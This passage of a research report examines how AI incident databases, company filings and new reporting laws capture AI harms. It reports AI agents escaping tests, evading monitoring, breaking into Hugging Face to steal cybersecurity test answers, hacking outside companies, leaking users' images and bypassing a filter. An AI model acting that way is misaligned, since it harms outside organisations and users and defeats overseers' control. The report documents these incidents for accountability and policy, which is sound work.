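| 9 February to 12 March 2026 | 319 | 10.0 |
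| June 2026 | 158 | 5.3 |
| July 2026 | 306 | 9.9 |
| 30 days to 7 August 2026 | 338 | 11.3 |

The average daily count in July was about the same as in February and March. News coverage emphasised that the monthly count had nearly doubled since June, which was a quiet month. The daily average for the 30 days to 7 August was a record, but it was less than a tenth above the previous peak of 10.5 in March.

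By 9 August the Observatory had identified 1,664 incidents. The IT之家 headline puts all of them in 2026, but the article's text gives no starting date. Eastern Eye also reported more than 1,600 for 2026 alone. If the total includes the 65 incidents from the first month of collection, the figure for 2026 is at most 1,599.

The growth in incidents could come from worse behaviour, more use of AI agents or more posting. Shaffer Shane and colleagues tried to control for posting by comparing the first and last months of their study. Incidents rose 4.9-fold, while posts that passed the first filter rose 1.7-fold and general complaints about AI rose 1.3-fold. If the model's error rate stayed the same, false cases would also have risen only 1.7-fold, so its mistakes can't explain the difference.

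That comparison accounts for the volume of posts but not for what people chose to post. The last month of the study began on 9 February, just before the attack on Shambaugh became widely known, and the publicity may have encouraged other users to share screenshots of misbehaving agents.

It also does not account for changes in how much people used agents. OpenClaw came out in November 2025, and several companies released models better suited to agent work during the same five months. Nobody outside the companies knows how many tasks people gave these agents. If people ran three times as many agents in March as in October and were 1.6 times as likely to post about a bad experience, the count would have risen 4.8-fold with no change in how the agents behaved.

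The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate these causes. The daily rate fell by about half between March and June and then recovered, which suggests that me-too posting and heavier use matter more than the headlines implied. Models' behaviour could have improved and then worsened, for example after a new release, but changes in what people were using and talking about are at least as likely an explanation. The Observatory says a growing share of its cases are severe, which could mean that behaviour is getting worse or that users are giving agents more access.

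The Centre isn't neutral either, since it wants companies to disclose serious cases and governments to have emergency powers to restrict AI services, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). The Centre's figures are good evidence that such behaviour occurs outside laboratories and that many users have encountered it, but weak evidence that a given agent is more likely to misbehave than it was a year ago.

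### Published cases that databases leave out

Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database (AIID) captured only a small fraction of the incidents they studied, though they didn't give a number. One incident it did capture was the attack on Shambaugh, which had press coverage.

The OECD's monitor, AIM, picked up news about the Observatory but not its individual cases. The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) records more than 300 cases from July as one incident. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), an entry from March, apparently does the same with the original 698, so about a thousand cases became two entries. A researcher who removed composite stories, as Mengesha and colleagues did in their study of chatbots and self-harm, would exclude both entries.

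The summer entry also makes the cases sound worse than they were. The explanation that AIM's language model generated for the label listed "injury to persons via cyberattacks" among the harms, but the Observatory had said that most of its cases caused no significant harm.

Database editors would need far more time or help to import the Observatory's cases one by one. The AIID has recently added about 50 records a month. At that pace, its editors would need six months to process the Observatory's cases from July alone, although many would fail the AIID's test for harm.

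Collecting posts from X also replaces one bias with another. Software developers wrote most of the posts behind the 2026 cases, so the Observatory has many cases of deleted code and probably very few from hospitals or schools. Harm to a patient who isn't on X, or who doesn't recognise an AI error, is no more likely to be recorded there than in a newspaper.

### Countries and languages with few records

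Mengesha and colleagues point out that news-based databases over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English. Figures by country are scarce, but the available ones fit this. Wikipedia's list of deaths linked to chatbots is mostly American, and the Slovenian researchers who searched AIM for incidents in their own country got only two results.

If AIID editors had found cases everywhere at the same rate per person as Atherton did in Kosovo's local news, they would have added more than 60,000 records in three months instead of 148. That isn't an estimate of the true number, since Kosovo had just had an election and some of its cases were older. But the difference is so large that the AIID's totals for two countries are little help in judging which has more AI harm, unless somebody searched both equally well.

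A database with articles in many languages doesn't necessarily cover incidents in many countries. AIM's March entry on disobedient chatbots includes Greek news stories about what was apparently the British study, and most of the stories in its first entry on Adam Raine's death in California were in Spanish. Journalists in smaller countries often translate foreign stories, and a program that counts languages could wrongly count these translations as local reporting.

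An outrageous event involving a famous product also gets more attention than a steady stream of fakes in a poorer country. The AI Incident Database's roundup for June and July 2025 contrasts antisemitic posts by Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, with deceptive clips circulating in places with conflict, fragile institutions and few international reporters. Grok's posts drew sustained coverage and a quick response from the platform. The clips got less scrutiny, even though their combined effect could be substantial.

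Local reporters have often published these cases already, so databases need contributors who read the local press. Databases should also record which countries and languages those contributors searched, so that readers can tell whether a country has no entries because nobody looked or because contributors found nothing.

### Security episodes inside AI companies

AI companies have far more cases on file than any public database. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios on 26 September 2026, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Even 20,000 would be more than ten times the number in the AIID.

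*AI*, a newsletter post by Parekh (2026), summarises the Axios story and statements by both companies. It describes episodes in which models got around safeguards, left closed test environments, took over websites or tried to evade monitoring. Some happened because testers were deliberately trying to make a model misbehave, while others happened in the real world. Many were not yet public, and people who spoke to Axios thought the total could grow.

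There seems to be no public count of how many caused harm. The companies and outside testers have acknowledged a much smaller number of episodes that affected other people:

- OpenAI disclosed dozens of incidents in which its agents sent data from internal training and testing systems to outside websites. The data included 53 images that users had given to ChatGPT. The company said it had worked to remove most of them.
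- OpenAI also acknowledged that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this the most severe incident so far and said the wider review had been slower than the company would have liked.
- Anthropic disclosed that models it was testing had broken into three outside companies.
- Two independent testing organisations found further attempts to compromise outside systems, some of them successful, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). One of the two, the UK AI Security Institute, documented 19 unsanctioned actions by an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model.

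Dozens of episodes had been disclosed, while tens of thousands were under investigation. That gap could mean that almost all of the rest were harmless, or equally that the companies hadn't finished checking. The Axios total therefore can't be added to a count of AI harms or dismissed as a count of laboratory exercises.

Security teams use "incident" for many events that an AI incident database would reject. The databases' definitions suggest these answers:

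| Episode | AIID incident? | OECD incident? |
|---|---|---|
| A model breaks the rules of a closed test and affects nothing outside it | No | No, at most a hazard |
| An agent gets out, and an engineer stops it before it does damage | Probably, as a near harm | No, a hazard |
| An agent breaks into another organisation's system | Yes | Yes, if it damaged property, disrupted critical infrastructure or violated rights |
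| An agent posts users' private images on a public website | Yes | Yes, as a violation of rights |

Near harms would cause the most argument, because the AI Incident Database counts them only if something outside the AI system prevented the damage. An engineer who shuts down an agent is clearly outside the system, but it is less clear whether an automatic monitor that the same company built around the agent is too. The answer could determine whether thousands of episodes qualify for the database.

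The AI Incident Database (AIID) can include episodes that happened in a laboratory. Incident 1633, dated 26 July 2026, covers unsanctioned behaviour during security tests, and its four reports include the AI Security Institute's own account. The Institute counted 19 actions, but the AIID has only one record for its account. Even if the companies published all their episodes, counting the records wouldn't necessarily produce a useful total.

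Companies could help without releasing sensitive details by publishing how many episodes stayed inside a test, how many reached an outside system and how many harmed somebody. Anthropic has taken some steps towards this. According to Parekh, its safety document for Opus 5.5 includes how often the model did things the company considered unusual or problematic. Anthropic has also commissioned an outside organisation to examine its models' behaviour. Companies with embarrassing figures are unlikely to volunteer them, which is the main argument for a legal duty to report.

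### People who can't publicise a harm

Victims and witnesses also keep harm private, often because they have little choice. Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that developers may be unable to share a transcript because it contains their employer's confidential information. Someone who accepts a settlement may have to agree not to discuss what happened. A tenant or benefit claimant who suspects an automated decision may have no lawyer or reporter to call.

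This distortion is hard to measure because databases generally describe the harm without explaining how it became public. Much of Wikipedia's list of chatbot deaths, for example, comes from lawsuits. Some other bereaved families surely had similar evidence but no means of suing, and the list can't be used to count them.

Databases could record whether each case first became public through a court, regulator, newspaper, company or victim. If nearly all the cases from one country came through lawsuits, researchers would know to look there for people who can't afford to sue. Confidential reports from tenants' groups, unions or legal-aid offices could bring in some of the missing cases. Editors would then have to decide what to do with evidence they can't publish, and current rules for public databases handle such evidence poorly.

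### Harms that came to light late

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic said that models it was testing had hacked into three outside companies earlier in the year without anyone detecting it (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A researcher who counted such events in the spring would have missed all three. The disclosure came just over a week after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, so someone who sorted the cases by publication date would see a sudden cluster that partly reflects when the companies looked for incidents and disclosed them.

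The leak of the 53 images is harder to remedy. OpenAI's agents had posted them without the company's knowledge, and OpenAI said it couldn't notify the users. People who don't know about the leak can't complain to a regulator or talk to a reporter about it. An incident database can record the leak because OpenAI disclosed it, but it can't include the victims' accounts.

Outsiders can sometimes find such cases. Researchers using data from the AI research company Transluce found that OpenAI's agents made more than 16,000 requests to a United Nations data site between April and June and got around a filter meant to block them. The *Wall Street Journal* reported this in late September, so the public record was at least three months behind.

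Reporting rules alone wouldn't have helped in these cases, because nobody had noticed the harm. To find such harm, companies have to keep their logs long enough for somebody to search them, and the search has to cover ordinary activity as well as alarms. For automated decisions about flats or loans, the equivalent is to check a random sample of refusals, including undisputed ones.

### Slow harms and children

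A teenager's dependence on a chatbot develops gradually, so there is no single event for a database to record. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, studied 1,331 incidents involving children and found far more cases of sudden, visible harm than of gradual harm. They took 1,143 incidents from AIM, 141 from the AIAAIC Repository and 47 from the AIID. They had removed duplicates, so these figures don't show how many of the cases each database contained.

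The researchers gave each incident one main type of harm to the individual child where the reporting allowed it. These are some of their counts:

| Type of harm | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Sexualisation, such as fake nude images | 316 |
| Sexual exploitation | 131 |
| Addiction or compulsive use | 79 |
| Self-harm | 69 |
| Emotional distress | 36 |
| Anxiety | 0 |
| Desensitisation, such as getting used to violence | 0 |

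AI may have made children anxious even though the counts for anxiety are zero. A child whose classmates pass around a fake nude image of her is very likely to be anxious, but each incident gets only one code, so her case counts only as sexualisation. Anxiety that builds up over months of using an app may never produce an event that a reporter or a court would describe. Jiao and colleagues therefore warn against reading their ranking as evidence that sexualisation is a bigger problem than dependency.

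The coding is also somewhat uncertain. When two annotators categorized the harm in a sample of 150 incidents, their agreement was 0.73, below the 0.80 that researchers conventionally require for firm conclusions. The missing cases are a bigger problem, because better coding can't add incidents that never reached a database.

None of the 1,331 incidents includes a child's own account. The accounts all come from journalists, litigants, regulators or platforms. In Almendralejo, Spain, students used an app to make fake nude images of girls at their school in 2023. The girls had never used the app, so its records would contain nothing from them, and the public learned of the harm through adults. Near Baltimore in 2025, armed police handcuffed a student after an AI system mistook a bag of chips for a gun. That harm was obvious to adults, but they can easily miss a child who is ashamed of an image,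 or who thinks of a chatbot as a friend and sees nothing to report.

Jiao and colleagues didn't record which country the children lived in. The three databases rely mostly on English-language news and legal sources, so children outside English-speaking countries are probably under-represented. The databases could miss a child for several reasons at once, for example if she lives in a country with few reporters and is harmed slowly by a product that her parents don't understand.

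The researchers propose compulsory reports that state the child's age group, the setting and whether the child was using the system or only appeared in its output. This would make children much easier to find in the records, but a company or school would still fill in the form. To learn about the slow harms, somebody would have to survey the same children repeatedly over several years, directly and in confidence. The survey would also include children who had used the same products without being harmed, which no incident database does.

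## What 1,901 recorded incidents showed about company disclosures

Companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, must warn investors about their most important risks in a section of their annual reports. False or incomplete warnings can lead to lawsuits or even criminal charges, according to *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025). Allmendinger and colleagues compared the warnings with records of AI incidents to see whether companies had disclosed the kinds of harm their systems caused.

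The legal test is whether a reasonable investor would consider a risk important. Harm to other people therefore belongs in a filing only if it could hurt the company financially. In December 2018, for example, a machine in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. Amazon's annual reports from before and after the accident don't mention any harm that AI could cause, so the researchers counted the risk as undisclosed. Whether the machine used AI is debatable, since the official investigation blamed only "an automated machine".

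### How the researchers matched incidents to filings

The researchers pooled 9,001 incidents from the AI Incident Database (AIID), the AIAAIC Repository and AIM, and compared them with company filings in four steps:

1. Merging. Software joined records that shared an AIID number or a link to the same article. It then grouped similar records dated within 45 days of each other, and a language model decided which of them described the same event. When unsure, the model had to keep records apart, because a wrong merge would erase an incident.
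2. Coding the incidents. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 read the records and the articles they linked to. It identified who had made and used the AI system, whom it harmed and when the harm began. It also gave each incident one of 24 risk types, such as fraud or loss of privacy, and had to support every label with an exact quotation.
3. Coding the filings. The model looked for the same risk types in passages about AI, using 18,229 filings by 328 companies.
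4. Matching. For each incident, the researchers checked whether the company's filings already named that risk type when the harm began, and whether they did so after its next quarterly or annual report.

The last step excluded most of the 9,001 incidents. In 6,771 of them, no company that files with the SEC had made or used the system. Another 329 lacked a suitable filing from before or after the event, which left 1,901. Deliberate misuse, such as deepfake fraud, makes up 43% of the 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the remaining 1,901, because the culprit is often anonymous. The results are therefore a poor guide to deliberate misuse.

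The appendices don't give the number of incidents the databases share. Each of the 2,872 incidents from the AIID and the AIAAIC Repository could have been in one, two or all three databases. Researchers could use the overlap to estimate how many incidents the lists missed. If two independent lists of 1,000 incidents shared 500, each would contain about half of all incidents, and the true total would be about 2,000. These databases draw on many of the same newspapers, so such an estimate would probably be too low.

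### Half the incidents had no matching warning

In 950 of the 1,901 incidents, the company did not disclose the risk type before or after the harm. In 845, it disclosed the risk type both before and after, and in 99 only afterwards. In the remaining seven, the company had disclosed the risk type before the harm but dropped it afterwards.

Company filings covered the risk type for 67% of 796 system failures, which included malfunctions, false information and security holes. They covered it for only 2% of 169 "social system harms", such as propaganda, mass surveillance, damage to public information and the concentration of power.

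Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%. Just 23 incidents led them to revise a warning so that it named the technology, product or harm involved.

Allmendinger and colleagues think companies disclose a harm when somebody can hold them liable for it. A person injured in a crash can sue, but when propaganda damages public debate, no individual has an obvious claim. The wording of the filings fits this explanation. For 245 of the 383 disclosed incidents in the broad category of AI safety and failures, the relevant passages named only the company as a victim, for example of fines or lost revenue.

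Amazon and Apple fit the explanation less well. Amazon's filings had named the type of risk beforehand for only 8 of its 150 incidents, and Apple's for 12 of its 72, although some of these incidents also harmed the companies. The researchers suggest that a single incident may be too small to matter to investors in such a large company. They had no data on what any incident cost, so they can't tell whether the harms left out were costly. A missing warning also doesn't prove that a company broke the law.

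### Checks on the coding, dates and categories

The researchers compared Claude's labels with a human coder's on 100 incidents and 100 filing passages, and had a second model recode samples. They also used two models to recheck 94 incidents that counted as disclosed. Both models classified the company's warning as describing the right kind of harm in 89 of them. All the models were versions of Claude and could make the same mistakes, so the human comparison is the more independent check.

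Many of the warnings were vague. Microsoft's statement that "AI algorithms may be flawed" counted as a warning about false answers from its Bing chatbot. If the researchers had required a more specific warning, more than half of the incidents would have counted as undisclosed.

The choice of dates made little difference. Where both dates were known, the date in the record was typically 117 days after the harm began. Using the record date for every incident credits companies with some warnings they published after the harm began, but it lowered the undisclosed share only from 50% to 47%.

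The merging rules probably left some duplicates. For example, AIM's two entries on Adam Raine's death are eight months apart, far outside the 45-day window, so they could count as two incidents unless a shared link connects them.

The choice of categories matters much more. The researchers repeated the matching with seven broad headings instead of 24 risk types, and then counted a warning about any AI harm as a match.

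| What counted as a matching warning | All incidents undisclosed | System failures undisclosed | Social system harms undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same one of 24 risk types | 50% | 33% | 98% |
| The same one of seven headings | 42% | 33% | 58% |
| Any AI harm | 26% | 20% | 33% |

When harms are grouped under seven headings, a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers also counts as covering damage to public information, because both come under misinformation. Allmendinger and colleagues prefer the 24 types, which separate such different harms. That is reasonable, but it makes the result depend on some fine judgements.

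The word "inaccuracies" in Alphabet's annual report of January 2024 was enough to count as disclosing the risk of false information. However, a warning in the same passage that some uses of AI "may have broad effects on society" didn't count as disclosing a social system harm.

An incident's classification can also depend on what reporters discover. The coding rules class a fake political video as false information, a type of system failure, when nobody knows who made it, but as disinformation, a type of social system harm, if journalists trace it to a campaign. Companies disclosed fewer of the social system harms under all three standards, but the 98% figure applies only to the strictest one.

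### Which findings survive the bias towards large companies

Allmendinger and colleagues acknowledge that the databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft account for 76% of the matched incidents. This mix of companies strongly affects some findings but barely affects others.

The figure of one half is not a good estimate for AI companies in general. The eight companies with the most disclosed incidents had warned of that type of risk beforehand in 54% of their incidents, while the other 137 had done so in only 17%. The combined rate is 45%, but it would have been about 36% if each group had supplied half of the incidents.

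The study includes no privately owned companies. One of these, OpenAI, is linked to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet, so including it could have changed the result considerably.

Disclosure rates are also an unreliable basis for ranking companies by honesty. Tesla had warned of the type of risk involved in 93% of its incidents, compared with 41% for Meta. But Tesla's filings have described crashes involving its driver-assistance features for years, and such crashes dominate its record, whereas Meta's incidents involve many more kinds of harm.

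The difference between system failures and social system harms is better supported, because it also appears within individual companies. Thirteen companies had incidents of both kinds. At those companies, the share of incidents with an earlier warning was 52 percentage points higher for system failures, compared with 61 points in the full sample. Alphabet had warned of 66% of its system failures and none of its social system harms. Heavy press coverage of Google may increase the number of recorded Alphabet incidents, but it doesn't change what Alphabet wrote in its filings.

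The number of incidents makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Once a company leaves a risk type out of its filings, each of its incidents of that type counts as undisclosed until it changes the text. All 65 incidents of damage to public information were undisclosed, but a few omissions could account for all of them.

The recent growth in warnings is also fairly well established. At the end of 2022, 13% of the companies named some kind of AI harm in their filings, and by the third quarter of 2026, 57% did. These percentages come from the filings, so increased news reporting or database editing can't explain the rise, but they cover only companies with at least one recorded incident.

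It is harder to tell whether companies learn from their own failures. The researchers found 972 cases of a company starting to disclose a type of risk, and only 6% came within a year of a recorded incident of that type at the same company. Some of the others may have followed incidents that never reached a database. There is better evidence that companies were responding to something they had in common, since more than a quarter of the new disclosures came in the first three months of 2024.

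### Whether companies reported the event itself

A company can warn in its filings that chatbots make mistakes without disclosing that its own chatbot made one last month. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) matched 307 AIID incidents to 21 companies and searched the companies' filings from the 12 months after each incident to see whether they disclosed it.

| Disclosure in the filings | Incidents |
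|---|---|
| The specific incident | 4 |
| Only a lawsuit or other legal consequence | 3 |
| Only general language about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 |
| Nothing related | 22 |

Companies specifically identified four incidents, or 1.3% of the total, which is close to the 1.7% that Allmendinger and colleagues found with a different method. Two of the four had large financial effects. The property company Zillow reported charges of about $304 million for closing a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. General Motors reported a $478 million restructuring charge at Cruise, its self-driving car company.

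The two studies used different standards for general warnings. Chincholikar and Chawla's smaller study had the looser one, counting a passage if it concerned either the same class of technology or the same class of harm as the incident. They found nothing related for only 7% of incidents, while Allmendinger and colleagues found no matching risk type for half. Of the 278 cases in the smaller study with general language, only 84 had a passage that matched both the technology and the harm.

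Chincholikar and Chawla found that companies rarely report individual incidents, and this holds beyond the technology giants. The five companies with the most incidents disclosed three of 254 (1.2%), counting legal consequences, and the other 16 disclosed four of 53 (7.5%). General Motors accounts for three of those four. The overall rate would change with a different mix of companies.

The researchers also checked their keyword search by reading every relevant filing for 40 of the incidents, and found no disclosure that it had missed. A second coder disagreed with the first about how to classify each of the three legal cases. Depending on how those cases are classified, companies disclosed between five and seven of the 307 incidents in some useful way.

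### Research that needs examples more than totals

Some research questions don't require a complete count of incidents. Lee and colleagues used 321 reported incidents to build a list of AI privacy risks, and Raji and colleagues used 283 to classify AI failures, according to *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025). A few well-documented cases can show that such a list is missing a category, but not how common that type of incident is or whether there are harms that no reporter has described.

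In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) compared the ways people respond to AI incidents with a list of recommended safety measures from MIT. They took 9,705 entries from the same three databases and used a language model to extract the responses from one article per entry. The list had no separate categories for several common responses, including lawsuits, withdrawing a product, paying compensation and denying responsibility. At least three-quarters of the 6,893 entries they classified included a type of response that they had to add to the list.

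That proportion is less reliable than the new categories. The researchers didn't remove duplicate records of events that appeared in more than one database, and a company's internal repairs rarely make the news, so lawsuits and public denials probably make up too large a share of the total. When another model checked 375 extracted statements, it found 325 faithful to the source. Most errors came from dropping words that showed a claim was uncertain or who had made it. The articles also can't show whether a company did what it promised or whether the response worked.

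News reports are better evidence of what people said and did in public after a failure. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka examined 962 AIID incidents. Editors had tagged reports as responses in 48 of them. The tag was meant for official statements by the company or person responsible, but only five of the 163 tagged reports fitted that definition. Most of the others recorded reactions from victims, campaigners and lawmakers, or comments that a journalist or regulator had obtained.

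Richards and her colleagues then compared similar incidents that had led to different responses. Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay insulted users, but opened an official inquiry within a month when another of its systems harmed an organisation. They suggest that organisations get more substantial responses than ordinary users. Two events can't establish a general rule, but the suggestion is specific enough to test on more cases.

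They also found that the same known organisation had both built and used the system in 45% of all incidents in the database, but in only 33% of the 48 incidents with responses. That is about six fewer incidents than a 45% share would give, a difference that could be due to chance.

Their most detailed case began at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, where students reportedly circulated AI-generated nude images of female classmates in 2023. One parent wrote to the others asking them to demand a stronger response. The school promised to teach students about AI misuse, and a 14-year-old who said she was among the victims met lawmakers in Washington with her mother. State officials committed to drafting a law, and two members of Congress reintroduced a bill against such images. The police had not recovered any of the images, so the reports are weak evidence of what the students made. They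 document the public response much better, because reporters could quote the parents, the school and the lawmakers.

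## What regulators receive by law and what public records add

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Since January, California had required developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state. But a state official, Jonathan Snow, told a hearing on 10 August that this attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The public learned of the attack from the companies. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged five days later that its models were behind it, as Arnold and Llerena recount in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026).

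In securities filings, companies identify fewer than 2% of recorded AI incidents. Reports to safety regulators could fill some of that gap. The main legal duties to report on general-purpose AI are in the European Union, California and New York. All of them are new, and one of the EU's two duties has little practical effect yet.

### Who must report, and when

| | EU AI Act, Article 55 | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
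|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most powerful ones | Providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Same as California |
| What counts | Serious incidents | Serious incidents | Critical safety incidents | Same as California |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay" | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours; the same 24-hour rule |
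| Who sees the report | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The authority in the country where the incident happened | The Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Status in December 2026 | Applies since August 2025 | Little practical effect before December 2027 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

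In the EU, a serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The American definition is much narrower. The text of the California law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* list the same four kinds of critical safety incident:

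- Somebody steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true. The risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaped control.
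- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the last kind requires no actual harm. It is the closest match for the Hugging Face attack, since nobody was hurt and no one has reported damage near a billion dollars. It is debatable whether the agents deceived OpenAI and whether the attack showed a catastrophic risk, but Snow's answer suggests California reads the definition strictly.

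An amending regulation postponed the EU act's rules for high-risk systems, which older guides say start in August 2026. According to the law firm Cooley, the regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, and the Slovenian regulator AKOS lists the same December date. Article 73 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, so it may formally apply already. But it covers only high-risk systems, and companies will probably have nothing to report under it until the rules that define those systems take effect.

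New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The state can seek fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but only from developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller developers have the same duty to report incidents but do not face these fines.

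The public will see little of what is reported under either American law, because both exempt incident reports from public records requests. California's emergency office must send the governor and legislature a yearly summary from 2027, and New York's office must do so from 2028, but the incident information must be anonymous and aggregated. If California's summary lists a total of three incidents in a year, an AI Incident Database (AIID) editor won't be able to tell whether the database already has them. A developer that learns more after its first report may amend it but doesn't have to.

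### A chatbot death and an invented citation under each law

Suppose that a teenager in France dies by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, as Adam Raine did in California, and that a lawyer files a motion with invented citations, as Sullivan & Cromwell did.

| Law | Chatbot-related death | Invented court citation |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 55 | Possibly, if the model contributed to the death | Almost certainly not |
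| EU, Article 73 | Usually not, because a general chatbot isn't a high-risk system | No, because a lawyer's research tool isn't one either |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act, if the same events happened there | Almost certainly not | No |

The death could be reportable under Article 55 because the EU's definition includes harm that an AI system causes indirectly. But OpenAI would have to judge whether ChatGPT had contributed, and in the Raine case it denies responsibility. The family is likely to sue the same company that decides whether to report the death. The maker of a small companion app that runs on a less powerful model would have no duty under Article 55.

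A single death is far below the 50-victim threshold in California's and New York's definitions of catastrophic risk. The item on loss of control has no minimum number of victims, and neither law defines "loss of control". A lawyer could therefore argue that a chatbot that ignores its safety training is out of control. That argument seems weak, especially after California decided that an attack by about 700 agents didn't qualify.

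The invented citation is easier to classify. It causes no deaths, and the damage is far below the American thresholds. The EU act treats AI that helps judges research the law as high-risk, but not the same kind of tool in a lawyer's office. Even the provider of a judge's tool would have to report a false citation only if it led to something as serious as a breach of the right to a fair trial.

Regulators in California and New York would therefore learn of both events as everyone else does, through lawsuits, court filings and the press. Many of the episodes that AI companies were investigating in September 2026 probably fall below the same thresholds.

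A bereaved parent could still write to the state through a portal where members of the public can report incidents confidentially. The California emergency office links to the portal from its page on the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the formal name of SB 53. The office must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's, and the same narrow definition of an incident applies to both. If someone made the same evidence public, an AIID editor could use it to publish a record of the death.

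### How officials use public records

Officials have used public records to illustrate problems, start inquiries and produce statistics. One accurate record is enough to illustrate a problem, but the accuracy of a statistic depends on which records are missing.

In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), based on a review of 87 papers and three workshops on monitoring AI systems after release. About 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies attended the workshops. The report names the AIID, the OECD's monitor AIM and the MIT tracker as examples of incident databases but gives no totals from any of them. It also attributes the AIID to the Partnership on AI, which no longer runs it.

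The volunteers' experience influenced the NIST report more than their data did. Rao and colleagues cite the AIID editors' paper on how hard it is to define an incident and to record harm spread across thousands of people. One workshop participant complained that incidents are "so dependent on news coverage". Another didn't know where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. These anonymous remarks show that some practitioners see the problem, but not how many.

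Public disclosures have prompted official inquiries more directly. California legislators held their August hearing because Hugging Face and OpenAI had announced the attack. In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) cited "dozens of recent incidents" in which models had escaped from tests and exploited weaknesses elsewhere. A few confirmed escapes would have been reason enough to look into the law, so the number didn't need to be exact.

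In Britain, the Loss of Control Observatory gives its government funders leads that no company has to provide, though someone still has to investigate them.

The clearest statistical use is the OECD's own analysis of trends in AIM's news stories. The figures measure news coverage, so a minister would be wrong to quote them as the number of people harmed or to use them to rank countries by safety.

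### What compulsory crash reports contain

Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, has required companies to report certain crashes involving self-driving cars and advanced driver assistance. The requirement applies if the system was on at any time during the 30 seconds before the crash. Under the rules as amended in June 2025, companies have five days to report the most serious crashes, such as fatal ones. They must report less serious crashes of self-driving cars monthly if the damage exceeds $1,000.

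| Information | Compulsory report | Typical news story |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Make, model, year and mileage | Usually the make |
| Automated system | Whether it was on, and which version | Often unknown or disputed |
| Movement | Speed and manoeuvre before the crash | Only if police or a witness described them |
| Conditions | Weather, light, road surface and speed limit | Sometimes |
| Remaining evidence | Whether video or recorded vehicle data exists | Rarely |
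| The victim's account | No | Often |

Because every company has to answer the same questions, a researcher can compare crashes at night with crashes during the day, or one software version with the next. The reports also include minor collisions that no newspaper would cover. For 2025 alone, Mengesha and colleagues counted 70% as many self-driving crashes as the AIID had collected incidents of all kinds by spring 2026.

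The crash data still have gaps. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep the software version and crash description confidential, and Tesla did so for years. A carmaker whose vehicles automatically send it data will learn of more crashes than one that relies on customers' complaints. The reports also omit the miles driven, so researchers need another source to calculate a crash rate.

Companies also write the reports themselves. In October 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA. The dragging became public three weeks later, when California's motor vehicle department suspended the company's permits. Cruise agreed in 2024 to pay a $1.5 million penalty. A false compulsory report can mislead as much as a bad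 news story, but the regulator, unlike a volunteer editor, could demand the video and punish the company.

A similar form for chatbots could cover the model version, the length of the conversations, which safety measures were triggered and whether the logs still exist. OpenAI's count of how often ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to help became public only because his parents sued and the company responded. A compulsory form would give regulators the same count for cases where the family never went to court, along with the evidence needed to check it.

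### Combining compulsory, voluntary and public reports

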